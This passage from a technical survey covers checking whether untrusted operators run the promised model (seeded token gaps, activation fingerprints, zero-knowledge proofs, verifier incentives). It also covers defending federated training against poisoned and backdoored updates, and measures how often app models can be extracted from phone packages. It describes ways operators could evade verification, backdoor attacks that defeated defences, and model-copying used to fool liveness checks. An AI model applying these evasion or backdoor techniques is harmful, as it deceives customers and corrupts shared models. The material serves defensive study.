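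Once the operator has returned its text, the verifier feeds the prompt and the whole text through its own copy of the model. It doesn't have to write the text again one token at a time. A single pass gives the scores at every position, and the verifier adds the noise that the seed produces. If $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the noise and $T$ the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice is), the total is

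$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The verifier's own choice $\hat t$ is the token with the highest total. The test measures how far the operator's claimed token $t^*$ falls short of it:

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

Suppose the next word could be "aspirin", "ibuprofen" or "codeine", with scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 1.0. The temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, so the totals are 3.2, 3.5 and 1.4. The verifier would have chosen "ibuprofen". The gap is zero if the operator also returned "ibuprofen", 0.3 if it returned "aspirin" and 2.1 if it returned "codeine".

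Rounding differences between machines running the claimed model change the totals only slightly, so they usually alter the choice only when two tokens are almost tied, which makes the gap small. A quantised or smaller model changes the scores more and produces larger gaps more often. Karvonen and colleagues cap each gap so that one extreme token cannot dominate the result, and they assign the maximum gap to any token that the verifier's settings rule out.

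The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the operator if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first runs the same test on machines known to run the model correctly, preferably of every type the network accepts. The operator does no extra computation, but it must accept the customer's seed and use a known sampling method. The verifier needs the weights, so outsiders cannot use the test on a closed model.

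### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a batch of tokens from a cheating operator scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms, because AUC covers every threshold, including those that no network would use. The researchers also calculated a stricter AUC that covers only thresholds at which at most 1% of honest batches fail. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with the ordinary AUC first and the strict one second.

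| What the operator changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Stored calculations from earlier tokens at 8 bits | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 / 0.499 | 0.556 / 0.498 | 0.624 / 0.498 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

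A network that punishes operators should use the strict figures. By those figures, 300 tokens are not quite enough to catch a 4-bit model reliably, but 1,000 are.

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from different graphics processors, and the differences between those runs were larger than the effect of the change. When the verifier used the same processor type and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. For the two smaller models, which have 8 billion parameters, mixing processors made hardly any difference.

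In the raw scores for the 30-billion-parameter model, honest operators whose hardware or runtime differed from the verifier's had average gaps at least as large as those of some cheats. The verifier ran vLLM on an NVIDIA H200. An honest operator with an older A100 had an average gap of 0.02, the same as a cheat who stored earlier calculations at 8 bits. An honest operator using the Hugging Face runtime had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for a cheat with 4-bit weights. (These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out, which were more common with the 4-bit model.) Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for this model, so the headline figures apply to a network that has already settled on one runtime. They disclose the exclusion and argue that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

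A high score is therefore evidence of a different configuration, not of fraud. When the researchers tested five public hosts of a Llama model, two of the three that differed most from the reference were using an older prompt template.

### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

A token is weak evidence of which model ran, because a cheaper model often picks the same one. The model also computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the prompt and the token, and these differ even when the token is the same. If the operator sends a compact summary of the activations, the verifier can detect a change from far less text.

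*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations in the final layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Storing their positions and values would take 768 bytes (6 per activation), so it instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. Keeping every activation for those 32 tokens would take 262,000 bytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts the operator's summary if the differences stay below fixed limits.

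Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC recognised changed models, prompts and precision with 100% accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single set of limits for all models failed to detect small deviations such as quantisation. But when they trained a separate detector for each model on the same fingerprints, it recognised 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it detected 4-bit weights with a strict AUC of 0.985 from two tokens and 1.000 from four. To detect 8-bit storage of earlier calculations with an AUC of 0.999, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token on matching processors, compared with 0.6 for TOPLOC. When an H200 checked a run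 on an A100, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Activation fingerprints show that the promised model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. An operator can generate the answer with a smaller model, run it once through the promised model, and send genuine fingerprints. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Activation-DiFR's strict AUC for a wrong sampling seed was 0.51 with 16 tokens, hardly better than guessing.

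They argue that forging fingerprints would take a cheat as much computation as honest work. That is true of an operator who quantises the model and then needs the original's activations at every step. The argument is less convincing when a small model has already written the text, because they also estimate that a model processes existing text three to five times faster than it writes new text. The cheat would then use 20 to 33% of the large model's usual computation plus the small model's, which could still be less than honest work requires. For critical uses, they recommend checking both the fingerprints and the tokens.

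### Tests that need only the text

Many operators will not accept a seed or send fingerprints. A customer can instead compare the operator's answers with answers from a trusted source to check whether both could come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this model equality testing. They collect many answers to the same prompts from both sources and measure how much the two sets of text differ.

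Zhu and colleagues instead take one answer from the operator and about 100 from a local copy, and rank them all by the probability the local copy assigns them. If both sides run the same model, the operator's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If the operator's answers keep ranking near one end, the models differ.

These tests need much more text from the trusted copy, and they miss small changes. Karvonen and colleagues note that the rank test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, whereas Token-DiFR could do so within a few thousand tokens. Detection also depends on the size of the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applied a simple text classifier to Gao and colleagues' published data. The classifier perfectly separated the answers of a 4-bit Llama model with 70 billion parameters from those of the original, but for the 8-billion version its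 AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reduces the cost by asking questions with one-token answers and comparing how often each answer appears. The trusted source can be the developer's own paid service, so the customer doesn't need the weights and can test closed models too. With all of these methods, a wide range of texts would pass, whereas with a shared seed almost none would.

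### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data involved. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how an auditor can then confirm that a given answer follows from a given prompt and the committed weights. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model. The check makes no allowance for rounding, so a slightly quantised model fails as clearly as a completely different one. The auditor still needs the developer to say which commitment belongs to the advertised model.

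The obstacle is cost. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system from 2024 that took 986 seconds to commit to a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A newer system, published in 2025, needed about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion version. If every token of a 2,000-token answer required its own proof, the first system would take more than 18 days and the second about 61. (Some estimates multiply the commitment time by the number of tokens too, but weights that do not change should need only one commitment.)

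Progress since then has not closed the gap. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (April 2026) still puts the overhead of such proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. At that rate, proving an answer that took one second to produce would take between 17 minutes and nearly 3 hours. Ong and colleagues add that most systems require engineers to translate the model into a restricted form of arithmetic, which can reduce its quality and rules out the fastest runtimes.

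An auditor can save time by asking for proofs of only some of the model's layers. *NanoZK* points out that an operator who knows in advance which layers will be checked can tamper with the others. The auditor must therefore choose the layers unpredictably, and only after the operator has committed to its work.

### Does checking cost 1%?

*VeriLLM* claims that its verifiers can check an answer using about 1% of the computing resources needed to produce it. The saving comes from processing the finished text in one parallel pass, as in Token-DiFR. The paper's supporting formula sets this fraction equal to the prompt's share of all the tokens. In the paper's own test, with 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, that share is 80%, so the formula does not support the claim.

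The measured times are better evidence. Inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifiers' pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. The paper also reports an overhead of 0.78%, which seems to cover only signatures and other cryptographic steps. Several verifiers check each answer at the same time, so they add more work than delay. Three verifiers that each spend 33 milliseconds add about 8% to the computing time for inference.

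These figures also depend on how the operator works. Checking was 39 times faster than inference in this test. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used TOPLOC to check text from untrusted machines while training a model, reports a factor of up to 100, while Karvonen and colleagues estimate three to five. The factors probably differ because a busy server writes many answers at once, which uses its processor more efficiently and leaves the verifier less room to be faster. With a factor of three to five, checking every answer adds 20 to 33% to the computation needed for inference, but checking a random 1% of answers adds only 0.2 to 0.33%. Sampling is therefore a more dependable way to reduce the computation needed for verification than fast replay.

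The protocol also checks the verifiers. Most operators are honest most of the time, so a verifier could skip the work, approve everything and collect its fee. To prevent this, each verifier must first publish a hash that commits it to the activations it calculated, then reveal entries that the network picks at random. A verifier that did no calculation has no plausible values to reveal and loses its deposit.

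Dishonest verifiers could still outvote honest ones. If 30% of verifiers are dishonest and the network picks three at random, dishonest ones hold a majority about 22% of the time. *VeriLLM* requires only that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, because a rejected operator can appeal to a larger group. In this example, the group would need about 58 members to decide correctly 99% of the time, according to the paper's formula. The formula is conservative, so a smaller group might be enough, but 58 verifiers at 33 milliseconds each would use about one and a half times the computation of the original answer. Verification therefore takes little computation only if few operators appeal.

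Two other requirements affect the overhead. The operator has to record its activations for every token, roughly 9 megabytes per request at each handoff between machines for the tested 7-billion-parameter model. The limits on acceptable rounding differences also need calibration on real hardware. With the chosen limits, verifiers detected 99.85% of attacks but also rejected 1.9% of honest work. These figures all come from tests on one model, and an honest operator with an unusual chip might fail far more often than 1.9% of the time, since every verifier would see the same discrepancy.

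### Operators who know the test

The quantisation experiments mostly involve operators who do not try to avoid detection. *One Token Is Enough* distinguishes three kinds of cheat. The simplest substitutes another model whatever the request. A more careful one recognises published test questions and sends those to the genuine model. The most capable tries to imitate the genuine model's pattern of answers.

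Karvonen and colleagues tried one way of making a quantised model imitate the original. A simple test measures how improbable the operator's text is, on average, according to the trusted model. When they adjusted the quantised model's temperature until this average matched the original's, the simple test did little better than guessing. Their own test, Token-DiFR, still worked, because changing the temperature doesn't make the model choose the particular tokens expected from the seed. Token-DiFR is weaker when operators don't accept seeds. The customer can then ask for greedy decoding, which involves no random noise, but an operator could serve the genuine model for those requests and a different one for the rest.

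Fingerprints face a different threat. They have to tolerate rounding differences, so tampering that changes the fingerprint only slightly may go undetected. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests its scheme against tampering that keeps the change small in the layer where the scheme takes its fingerprint. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four schemes, including TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR, on models split among several operators, one of whom was a saboteur. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and scheme, the checker never identified the saboteur.

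A saboteur of this kind runs the correct weights and saves no money, so the result does not mean that a cheap substitute would pass the same checks. The result is more worrying for penalties, which have to fall on the right operator, because in many of these cases the checker noticed that something was wrong but blamed an honest participant or nobody. Cankaya's exact comparison would leave a saboteur no tolerance to exploit, but would require much stricter record-keeping.

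### How many answers to check

Suppose an operator substitutes a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, and a check of one answer catches a substitution 99% of the time. A randomly chosen check then finds one with a probability of 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The chance that at least one of 60 checks succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0495)^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

If the operator substitutes only 1% of its answers, the customer needs about 302 checks to reach the same confidence. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 60 checks are as informative about a million answers as about ten thousand. The operator must not be able to tell which answers the customer will check.

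False alarms add up in the same way. If each check wrongly fails 1% of honest answers, an honest operator has a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 60. If the customer waits for three failures before acting, the risk of acting against an honest operator falls to about 2%, but the chance of catching the 5% cheat drops to about 70%. A better approach is to re-examine a failed answer with a more sensitive test, ideally on the operator's type of processor, because repeating the same test on the same mismatched hardware would only repeat the error.

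Detecting a substituted model from a single answer 99% of the time also requires enough tokens in that answer. For 4-bit weights, Token-DiFR needs closer to 1,000 tokens than 300, while activation fingerprints need only a few. Combining tokens from many answers does not solve this when the operator cheats only occasionally. The 4-bit model's average gap is 0.05, so using it for 5% of the answers raises the overall average by 0.0025, less than the 0.02 that an honest change of processor can cause.

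### When cheating stops paying

A network can also discourage substitution without catching every case. Let $s$ be what an operator saves by substituting one answer, $q$ the share of answers that the network checks, $d$ the chance that a check detects a substitution, $f$ the chance that it wrongly fails an honest answer, and $F$ the penalty. A cheat gains $s - qdF$ per substituted answer on average. An honest operator loses $qfF$ to false alarms. Honesty is the better choice when

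$$F > \frac{s}{q(d - f)}.$$

If the network checks 1% of answers, with $d$ at 99% and $f$ at 1%, the penalty must exceed about 102 times the saving on one answer. At that penalty, false alarms would cost an honest operator about 1% of that saving per answer.

An operator who secretly substitutes a smaller model can save very little per answer. On BeeNet, the small live network mentioned earlier, electricity costs an owner 0.078 dollars per million tokens when the card handles one request at a time. If a smaller model halved that (an assumption for illustration), the operator would save about 0.00002 dollars on a 500-token answer. A penalty of one dollar would outweigh the saving even if the network checked only one answer in 50,000. But an operator who cheated anyway would deliver about 50,000 bad answers on average before being caught. To protect customers, the network has to check more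 often than deterrence alone requires.

The calculation assumes that the operator cannot avoid the penalty. An operator who can open a new account for free could avoid it by abandoning the old one, so *VeriLLM* requires operators to pay a deposit and wait before withdrawing it. If the operator can substitute $B$ more answers between the failed check and the penalty, $F$ must increase by $Bs$.

The rewards and penalties for appeals also need to be set carefully. In *VeriLLM*'s example, an operator receives 6 units for an accepted answer and loses 2 for a rejected one. A successful appeal restores the 6, while a failed one brings the operator's total loss to 10. Appealing is therefore worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to succeed. An operator who expects most verifiers to be honest should appeal if it ran the model honestly, but not if it cheated.

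None of this deters an operator who alters answers for reasons other than money. Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular drug, for example, may gain far more from one altered answer than the computation is worth.

### Paid networks and personal devices

Recomputation requires the exact input. A customer of a paid network has already shown the prompt to an unknown operator, and can repeat the computation on a private machine without showing the prompt to anyone else. If the network appoints its own verifiers, they see the prompt too, so a customer with confidential material should test with invented prompts that look like ordinary ones. The network can also require operators to use a specified runtime, accept seeds and wait for payment.

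A phone's owner may have chosen a local model to keep the input private. The developer cannot replay a private conversation without receiving it, and may not know which settings, hidden instructions or chip produced the answer. Even the processor family can change the output. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested a model that turns text into lists of numbers and found that the same runtime gave slightly different results on Intel-type and Arm processors. In an 8-bit mode, values changed by up to 0.03 depending on which other texts were in the same batch. Someone who runs a model for their own use also receives no payment that could be withheld if a test fails.

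A pharmacist gains nothing by installing a worse pill model, so the scanner company does not need a test designed to catch cheating. It can send each scanner stored photographs with known answers and compare the scores with those from scanners of the same configuration. The photographs contain no patient data. Altered software could still recognise the test photographs and return the expected answers.

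## Training on devices: theory and experiments on corrupted contributions

Pharmacies photograph worn and unusual pills every day, and the scanner company's test set has few of them. The company would like to train on these photographs, but some show patients' names on prescription labels, so the pharmacies won't hand them over. Federated learning would let the company train on the photographs without collecting them. Each scanner trains its own copy of the model on its own photographs and sends back only the changed weights, which a server combines into a new shared model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and Apple for speech recognition in Siri.

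A scanner that only runs a model can harm only the pharmacy that uses it. If scanners also help train the model's next release, a corrupted one can affect the whole fleet.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard method comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In round $t$, the server picks a random set of devices $S_t$ and sends each the current weights $w_t$. Device $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and returns new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages what it receives, giving more influence to devices with more examples:

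$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k.$$

Suppose one weight in the pill model is 0.50, and three scanners with 100, 300 and 600 photographs return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. The new value is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51.

In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, training for several passes before each average reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They also found that averaging works only if the copies start from the same weights. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the combined model was much worse than either. A scanner that missed the last round therefore has to download the current model before it can contribute.

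At the end of a round the server has one file, which the company can test, hash and sign like any other. With personalisation, a scanner may also go on training with its own photographs and keep the resulting model locally, so that it gets better at recognising the drugs its pharmacy sells. A fleet of 100,000 personalised scanners can therefore contain 100,000 different models, and these need not match any release the company has tested.

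### Why an average is fragile

Suppose ten devices each propose a change to one weight. Nine send +1 and one sends −99. The mean is (9 − 99)/10 = −9, so a single device reverses the direction of the change. The median, the middle value when the proposals are in order, is still +1.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this weakness affects every weighted average in which each device has some influence. If the others' contributions are known, one device can produce any result. In the example, a device can make the mean $U$ by sending $10U - 9$. Researchers call a device "Byzantine" if it may send anything, whether because of an attacker, a crash or a broken sensor.

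Weighting by the number of examples adds another weakness, because the server usually has to rely on the device's own count. Limiting how much data any one device may contribute helps.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The simplest repair is to take the median of each weight separately. A trimmed mean instead discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. If the server trims 10% from each end in the example above, it discards −99 and one +1, and the remaining eight values average +1.

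Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how well any such method can do. Suppose $m$ devices have $n$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of the devices is faulty. For a well-behaved class of problems, and ignoring constants and logarithms, no method can reduce the error below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The trimmed mean reaches this limit. Adding more devices shrinks only the second term. If a tenth of the scanners are faulty, they do as much damage in a fleet of a million as in a fleet of a thousand, unless each scanner also has more photographs.

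Both methods treat each weight separately, which an attacker can exploit. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that a change can be small in every weight and still large overall. If an attacker moves a million weights by 0.001 each, the Euclidean distance is 1.

Krum, designed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. Let $n$ now be the number of devices and $f$ the number that may be faulty. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then uses the update with the lowest total. In the example with $f = 1$, each honest update has seven neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while the faulty one scores 7 × 100² = 70,000. Krum leaves distant updates out of the total because faulty devices could otherwise work together. Some would send extreme values to shift the centre of the group, and another would send an update at the new centre,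 which the server would then select.

The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with ten devices it covers three faulty ones but not four. It also requires honest updates to agree closely. With three of the ten faulty, Blanchard and colleagues' formula implies that an honest update should typically differ from the true update by less than about 11% of the true update's length. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first such proof for Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the best-scoring updates.

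### Honest devices that look faulty

These guarantees assume that all honest devices draw their data from the same distribution. A scanner in a cancer clinic photographs drugs that few other pharmacies stock, so its honest update may differ from most of the others. Krum is unlikely to select that update, and it will have little effect on the median. If this happens in every round, the shared model may never learn to recognize those drugs.

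Defences against corrupted contributions can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports a test with 1,000 devices and unevenly distributed pictures, in which plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and the trimmed mean 86.6%. Krum probably does so badly because it keeps one device's update and discards the rest.

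### How much damage a few devices can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested whether poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training, threatens systems of realistic size. They simulated 1,000 to 34,000 devices, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round, and tried to reduce the shared model's accuracy on all inputs. With plain averaging, an attacker who fully controlled 0.01% of the devices (at most three or four) reduced accuracy at recognising handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. When the attacker could change only the training data, on 0.1% of the devices, accuracy fell to 81.4%.

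Simple defences removed most of the harm. One of them, norm-bounding, shrinks any update larger than a set limit. Even with 1% of devices compromised, the attacks reduced the defended systems' accuracy by less than 1% in most settings.

The team concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which uses it. They argue, in part, that earlier studies assumed unrealistically powerful attackers, since 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. This argument is strong for Gboard but weaker for a small fleet. For the scanner company, 0.01% is ten scanners, which one pharmacy chain could own.

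The experiment also leaves out backdoors with hidden triggers. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested 13 defences against them. In its main set-up, twenty devices each exchange models with ten neighbours, without a central server, and three of the devices (15%) are malicious. The strongest attack, which adapts its trigger during training, defeated every defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with the trigger working at least 67.7% of the time on the worst-affected honest device.

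On traffic signs, Multi-Krum limited the same attack to a 4.6% success rate when all devices had similar pictures, but the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time when the pictures were unevenly distributed. Even then, every honest device still recognised at least 92.2% of ordinary signs, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

These results do not carry over directly to a system with a server, which can compare all the updates at once. In a smaller comparison with a server and a weaker attack, Multi-Krum and two other defences held the attack's success rate to about 16 to 21%, while three others failed, allowing rates of up to 84%. The malicious share is also far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

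Developers should be wary of a defence's published scores. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which models are hard to poison, and 40% tried only simple attacks.

### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

Every defence described so far requires the server to see individual updates, but these can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose update shows exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

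One way to do this is for each pair of devices to agree on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three devices have updates of 4, 7 and −2. With secret numbers of 50, 20 and 30 for the three pairs, they might send 74, −13 and −52. Each value looks meaningless, but the sum is 9, the same as 4 + 7 − 2. The server can calculate a mean from this sum, but not a median or a Krum score, and it cannot tell whether one of the hidden updates was −99. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan and Veit, 2018) pointed out that secure aggregation therefore prevents the server from detecting a poisoned contribution by its unusual size or direction.

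*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a partial solution, which is to divide the devices into random subgroups and let the server inspect each subgroup's total. With 100 devices in ten groups, two corrupted devices can corrupt at most two totals, so the median of the ten is still reliable. If ten devices are corrupted, about two-thirds of the groups will contain at least one, and the median is no longer reliable. Smaller groups would isolate the corrupted devices better but reveal more about each honest one.

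*BaFFLe* (2020) checks the shared model after each round while keeping the updates hidden. This preserves privacy, but the check, like any behavioural test, can miss a backdoor.

### Attested training

Remote attestation could let the server judge how a device trained instead of judging the update it sends. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, proposed such a system, called Sentinel, in September 2025. A recorder inside the device's TEE follows the training program as it runs. At the end of the round, the TEE signs a hash of four things:

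$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(CF, CV, \delta, ch)\big).$$

$CF$ is the path execution took through the program, and $CV$ is a record of the important variables, such as the learning rate, the loaded data and the weights. $\delta$ is the update, and $ch$ is the server's challenge for that round.

The server checks the signature and compares the path the program took with the one it should have taken. It also checks that the settings and the loaded data stayed unchanged during training, and that the weights changed only through the proper training steps. It excludes any update that fails a check. Because the server needs the update itself to check the signature, this design does not work with secure aggregation as it stands.

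On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, recording made training take 8.7 to 20% longer and increased memory use by less than 1%. Training a small image model on 256 pictures took 18.23 seconds with recording and 15.20 without. The server took less than 7 milliseconds to check a report.

In simulations with 100 devices, Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to zero in all eight tests. The attacks either diverted the program or replaced its data in memory, which the recorder is designed to detect, so the result mainly confirms that the design works as intended. Zhang and colleagues also claim the highest accuracy under attacks meant to degrade the model overall, but in their own results another method is more accurate in three of those eight tests.

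The recorder locks the training data only after the program has loaded it. If a pharmacist labels a hundred photographs with the wrong drug, the scanner will train on them as instructed and produce a valid report. Attested training can exclude altered programs, but the server still needs a robust way to combine updates when some come from unaltered programs that used bad data.

### Recording rounds and going back

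A company that trains this way creates a new model every round, perhaps several times a day, but it doesn't have to release them all. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that production systems keep the model in training separate from the one in use, so the company can test a candidate before any pharmacist relies on it. For each round, the company should keep the resulting model and a signed record.

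| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the starting and resulting models | Identifying the exact version before and after any round |
| Training program, settings and aggregation rule | Establishing how the server produced the model |
| Number of devices selected and accepted, by configuration | Finding rounds that relied on few or unusual devices |
| Test results for each drug | Finding the round in which a fault began |

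If the model takes up 20 megabytes, storing a copy from each of a thousand rounds takes only 20 gigabytes. Keeping every update from 500 scanners per round would take 10 terabytes, and would also preserve the private information that federated learning is meant to protect. McMahan and colleagues write that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral". If the company deletes them, however, it cannot later remove one scanner's contribution. FedRecover, a repair method that Khan and colleagues describe, estimates what clean training would have produced, but it needs stored models from individual devices.

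Suppose the company discovers a backdoor after round 80. It can try the trigger on each stored model, find that it first works on the model from round 50, and publish the model from round 49 as a new signed release. It then loses whatever honest scanners contributed in the 31 rounds since, and has to repeat that training, leaving out the corrupted devices if it can identify them. Continuing to train the current model instead is risky, because in some of Bouchiha and colleagues' tests the backdoor lasted more than 40 rounds under nearly every defence.

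### Limiting and testing local changes

Replacing the shared model does not repair a scanner that has already personalised the bad version. It is safer to leave the signed model unchanged and store local changes in a small separate file, with the hash of the model they apply to. The scanner can then delete that file to return to the tested release, and should ignore it when the shared model changes.

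The company can also limit how far local training moves the weights. The scanner can shrink any local change that exceeds a fixed length, as norm-bounding does for updates, or penalise distance from the shared model during training, as the Ditto method does. Neither limit guarantees good behaviour, since a small change to the right weights can plant a backdoor.

Each personalised scanner has its own configuration, so testing 29 scanners of the same type no longer verifies the others. Each scanner has to test itself before it uses a local change. It can process 500 stored photographs with known answers and report its score along with the hashes of both files. If it makes no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate on photographs of that kind is below about 0.6%.

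The stored photographs must include drugs that the pharmacy doesn't sell. A model that trains only on one pharmacy's stock can lose its ability to recognize other drugs, and the pharmacist would find out only when a patient brought in a pill from somewhere else. The test should also set a separate minimum score for each pair of drugs that would be dangerous to confuse, such as the two heart medicines, and the scanner should delete the local change if the updated model misses any of these minimums.

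## Field measurements: what is running on phones and private servers

The scanner company can ask each of its scanners for a report. An outsider who wants to know which models are on other people's devices has to rely on public sources, usually the app packages that stores distribute, the system software that phone makers publish, or servers that answer on the open internet. An app package contains the model the developer shipped, but it doesn't show which version any particular phone has installed.

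### Opening up app packages

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of this kind and is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found on-device machine learning in 1,468 of them. In 602 of those apps (41%), the models had no protection, so anyone could unpack the app and copy the models.

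The 41% mostly reflects apps from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps. On Google Play, about 74% of the apps with on-device models left them unprotected.

To tell protected models from unprotected ones, the researchers measured each file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are. An encrypted file looks almost random, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. They set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can also look random.

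The scan missed 30 of 219 apps known to use machine learning, or about 14%. The paper gives 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps in the test, half of which had no machine learning. Another 109 apps contained machine-learning software but no model, so they must have downloaded one after installation. The scan could not detect whether an app that came with a model later downloaded a replacement.

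Sun and colleagues also tried to copy encrypted models from a phone's memory, where an app has to decrypt them before use. They selected 82 apps but got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They obtained models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although they report success with 66% of protected apps. Because many developers buy models from the same suppliers, the same protected models turned up in 347 apps.

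When Huang, Zhang and colleagues later tried this method in a small pilot (*THEMIS*, 2025), it was less successful, failing on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some copies lacked the description of inputs and outputs needed to use them, and some apps decrypted their models with functions the method didn't recognise.

Newer crawls cover more apps, but their figures are hard to compare. For *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*, Li, Dang and colleagues searched an archive of 7.3 million Android packages and found 56,682 that used AI, including some that relied on cloud services. They classified only 520 models, or 0.25%, as encrypted. Sun and colleagues had used the same entropy threshold and found that 23% of the distinct models on Google Play were protected.

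It seems unlikely that developers gave up encryption on that scale. A scan can count an encrypted model only if it recognises the file as a model, which is difficult when the contents are unreadable and the name could be anything. Li and colleagues checked 50 of the files they had classified as encrypted and could not open any. This supports the classification of those files but does not show how many encrypted models the scan missed.

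Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2024 crawl of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted about 16,500 models. Taking models directly from app packages worked for 49% of all models but only 34% of the distinct ones, so widely reused models were apparently easier to extract. More elaborate attacks on memory and hardware, which had worked in laboratories, often failed on real apps.

### What a readable model is worth

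A thief who copies a model avoids paying to license or develop it. Sun and colleagues found that a supplier of face-recognition software charged 50,000 to 200,000 US dollars a year for an offline licence. They estimate that developing a model would cost about 772,000 dollars, but 94% of that is a year's salary for an assumed team of five engineers. The loss from theft would be far lower for a small model that one person trained in a month.

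To use a copied model file, a thief also needs to know how the app prepares the model's inputs and interprets its results. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that automates much of this work. It finds the parts of an app that run the model and writes a script to reuse them, which worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

A readable model can also help someone cheat the app it came from. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a real person, not a photograph. With a copy of the model, a fraudster can try thousands of altered pictures in private until one passes. The same liveness model was in 81 apps, so a picture that passed in one might well pass in the others.

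Auditors benefit from the same access. Sun and colleagues traced the liveness model across those 81 apps by its hash, without decrypting it. This works as long as every app contains the same encrypted file. If the supplier encrypted each customer's copy with a different key, the hashes would not match.

Li and colleagues used hashes to look for 90 public models and found them in 175 apps, often under new names such as "detect.tflite". If one of those models turned out to have a fault, an auditor could use the same method to find the affected apps and warn their developers. The search would miss any copy that a developer had fine-tuned or quantised.

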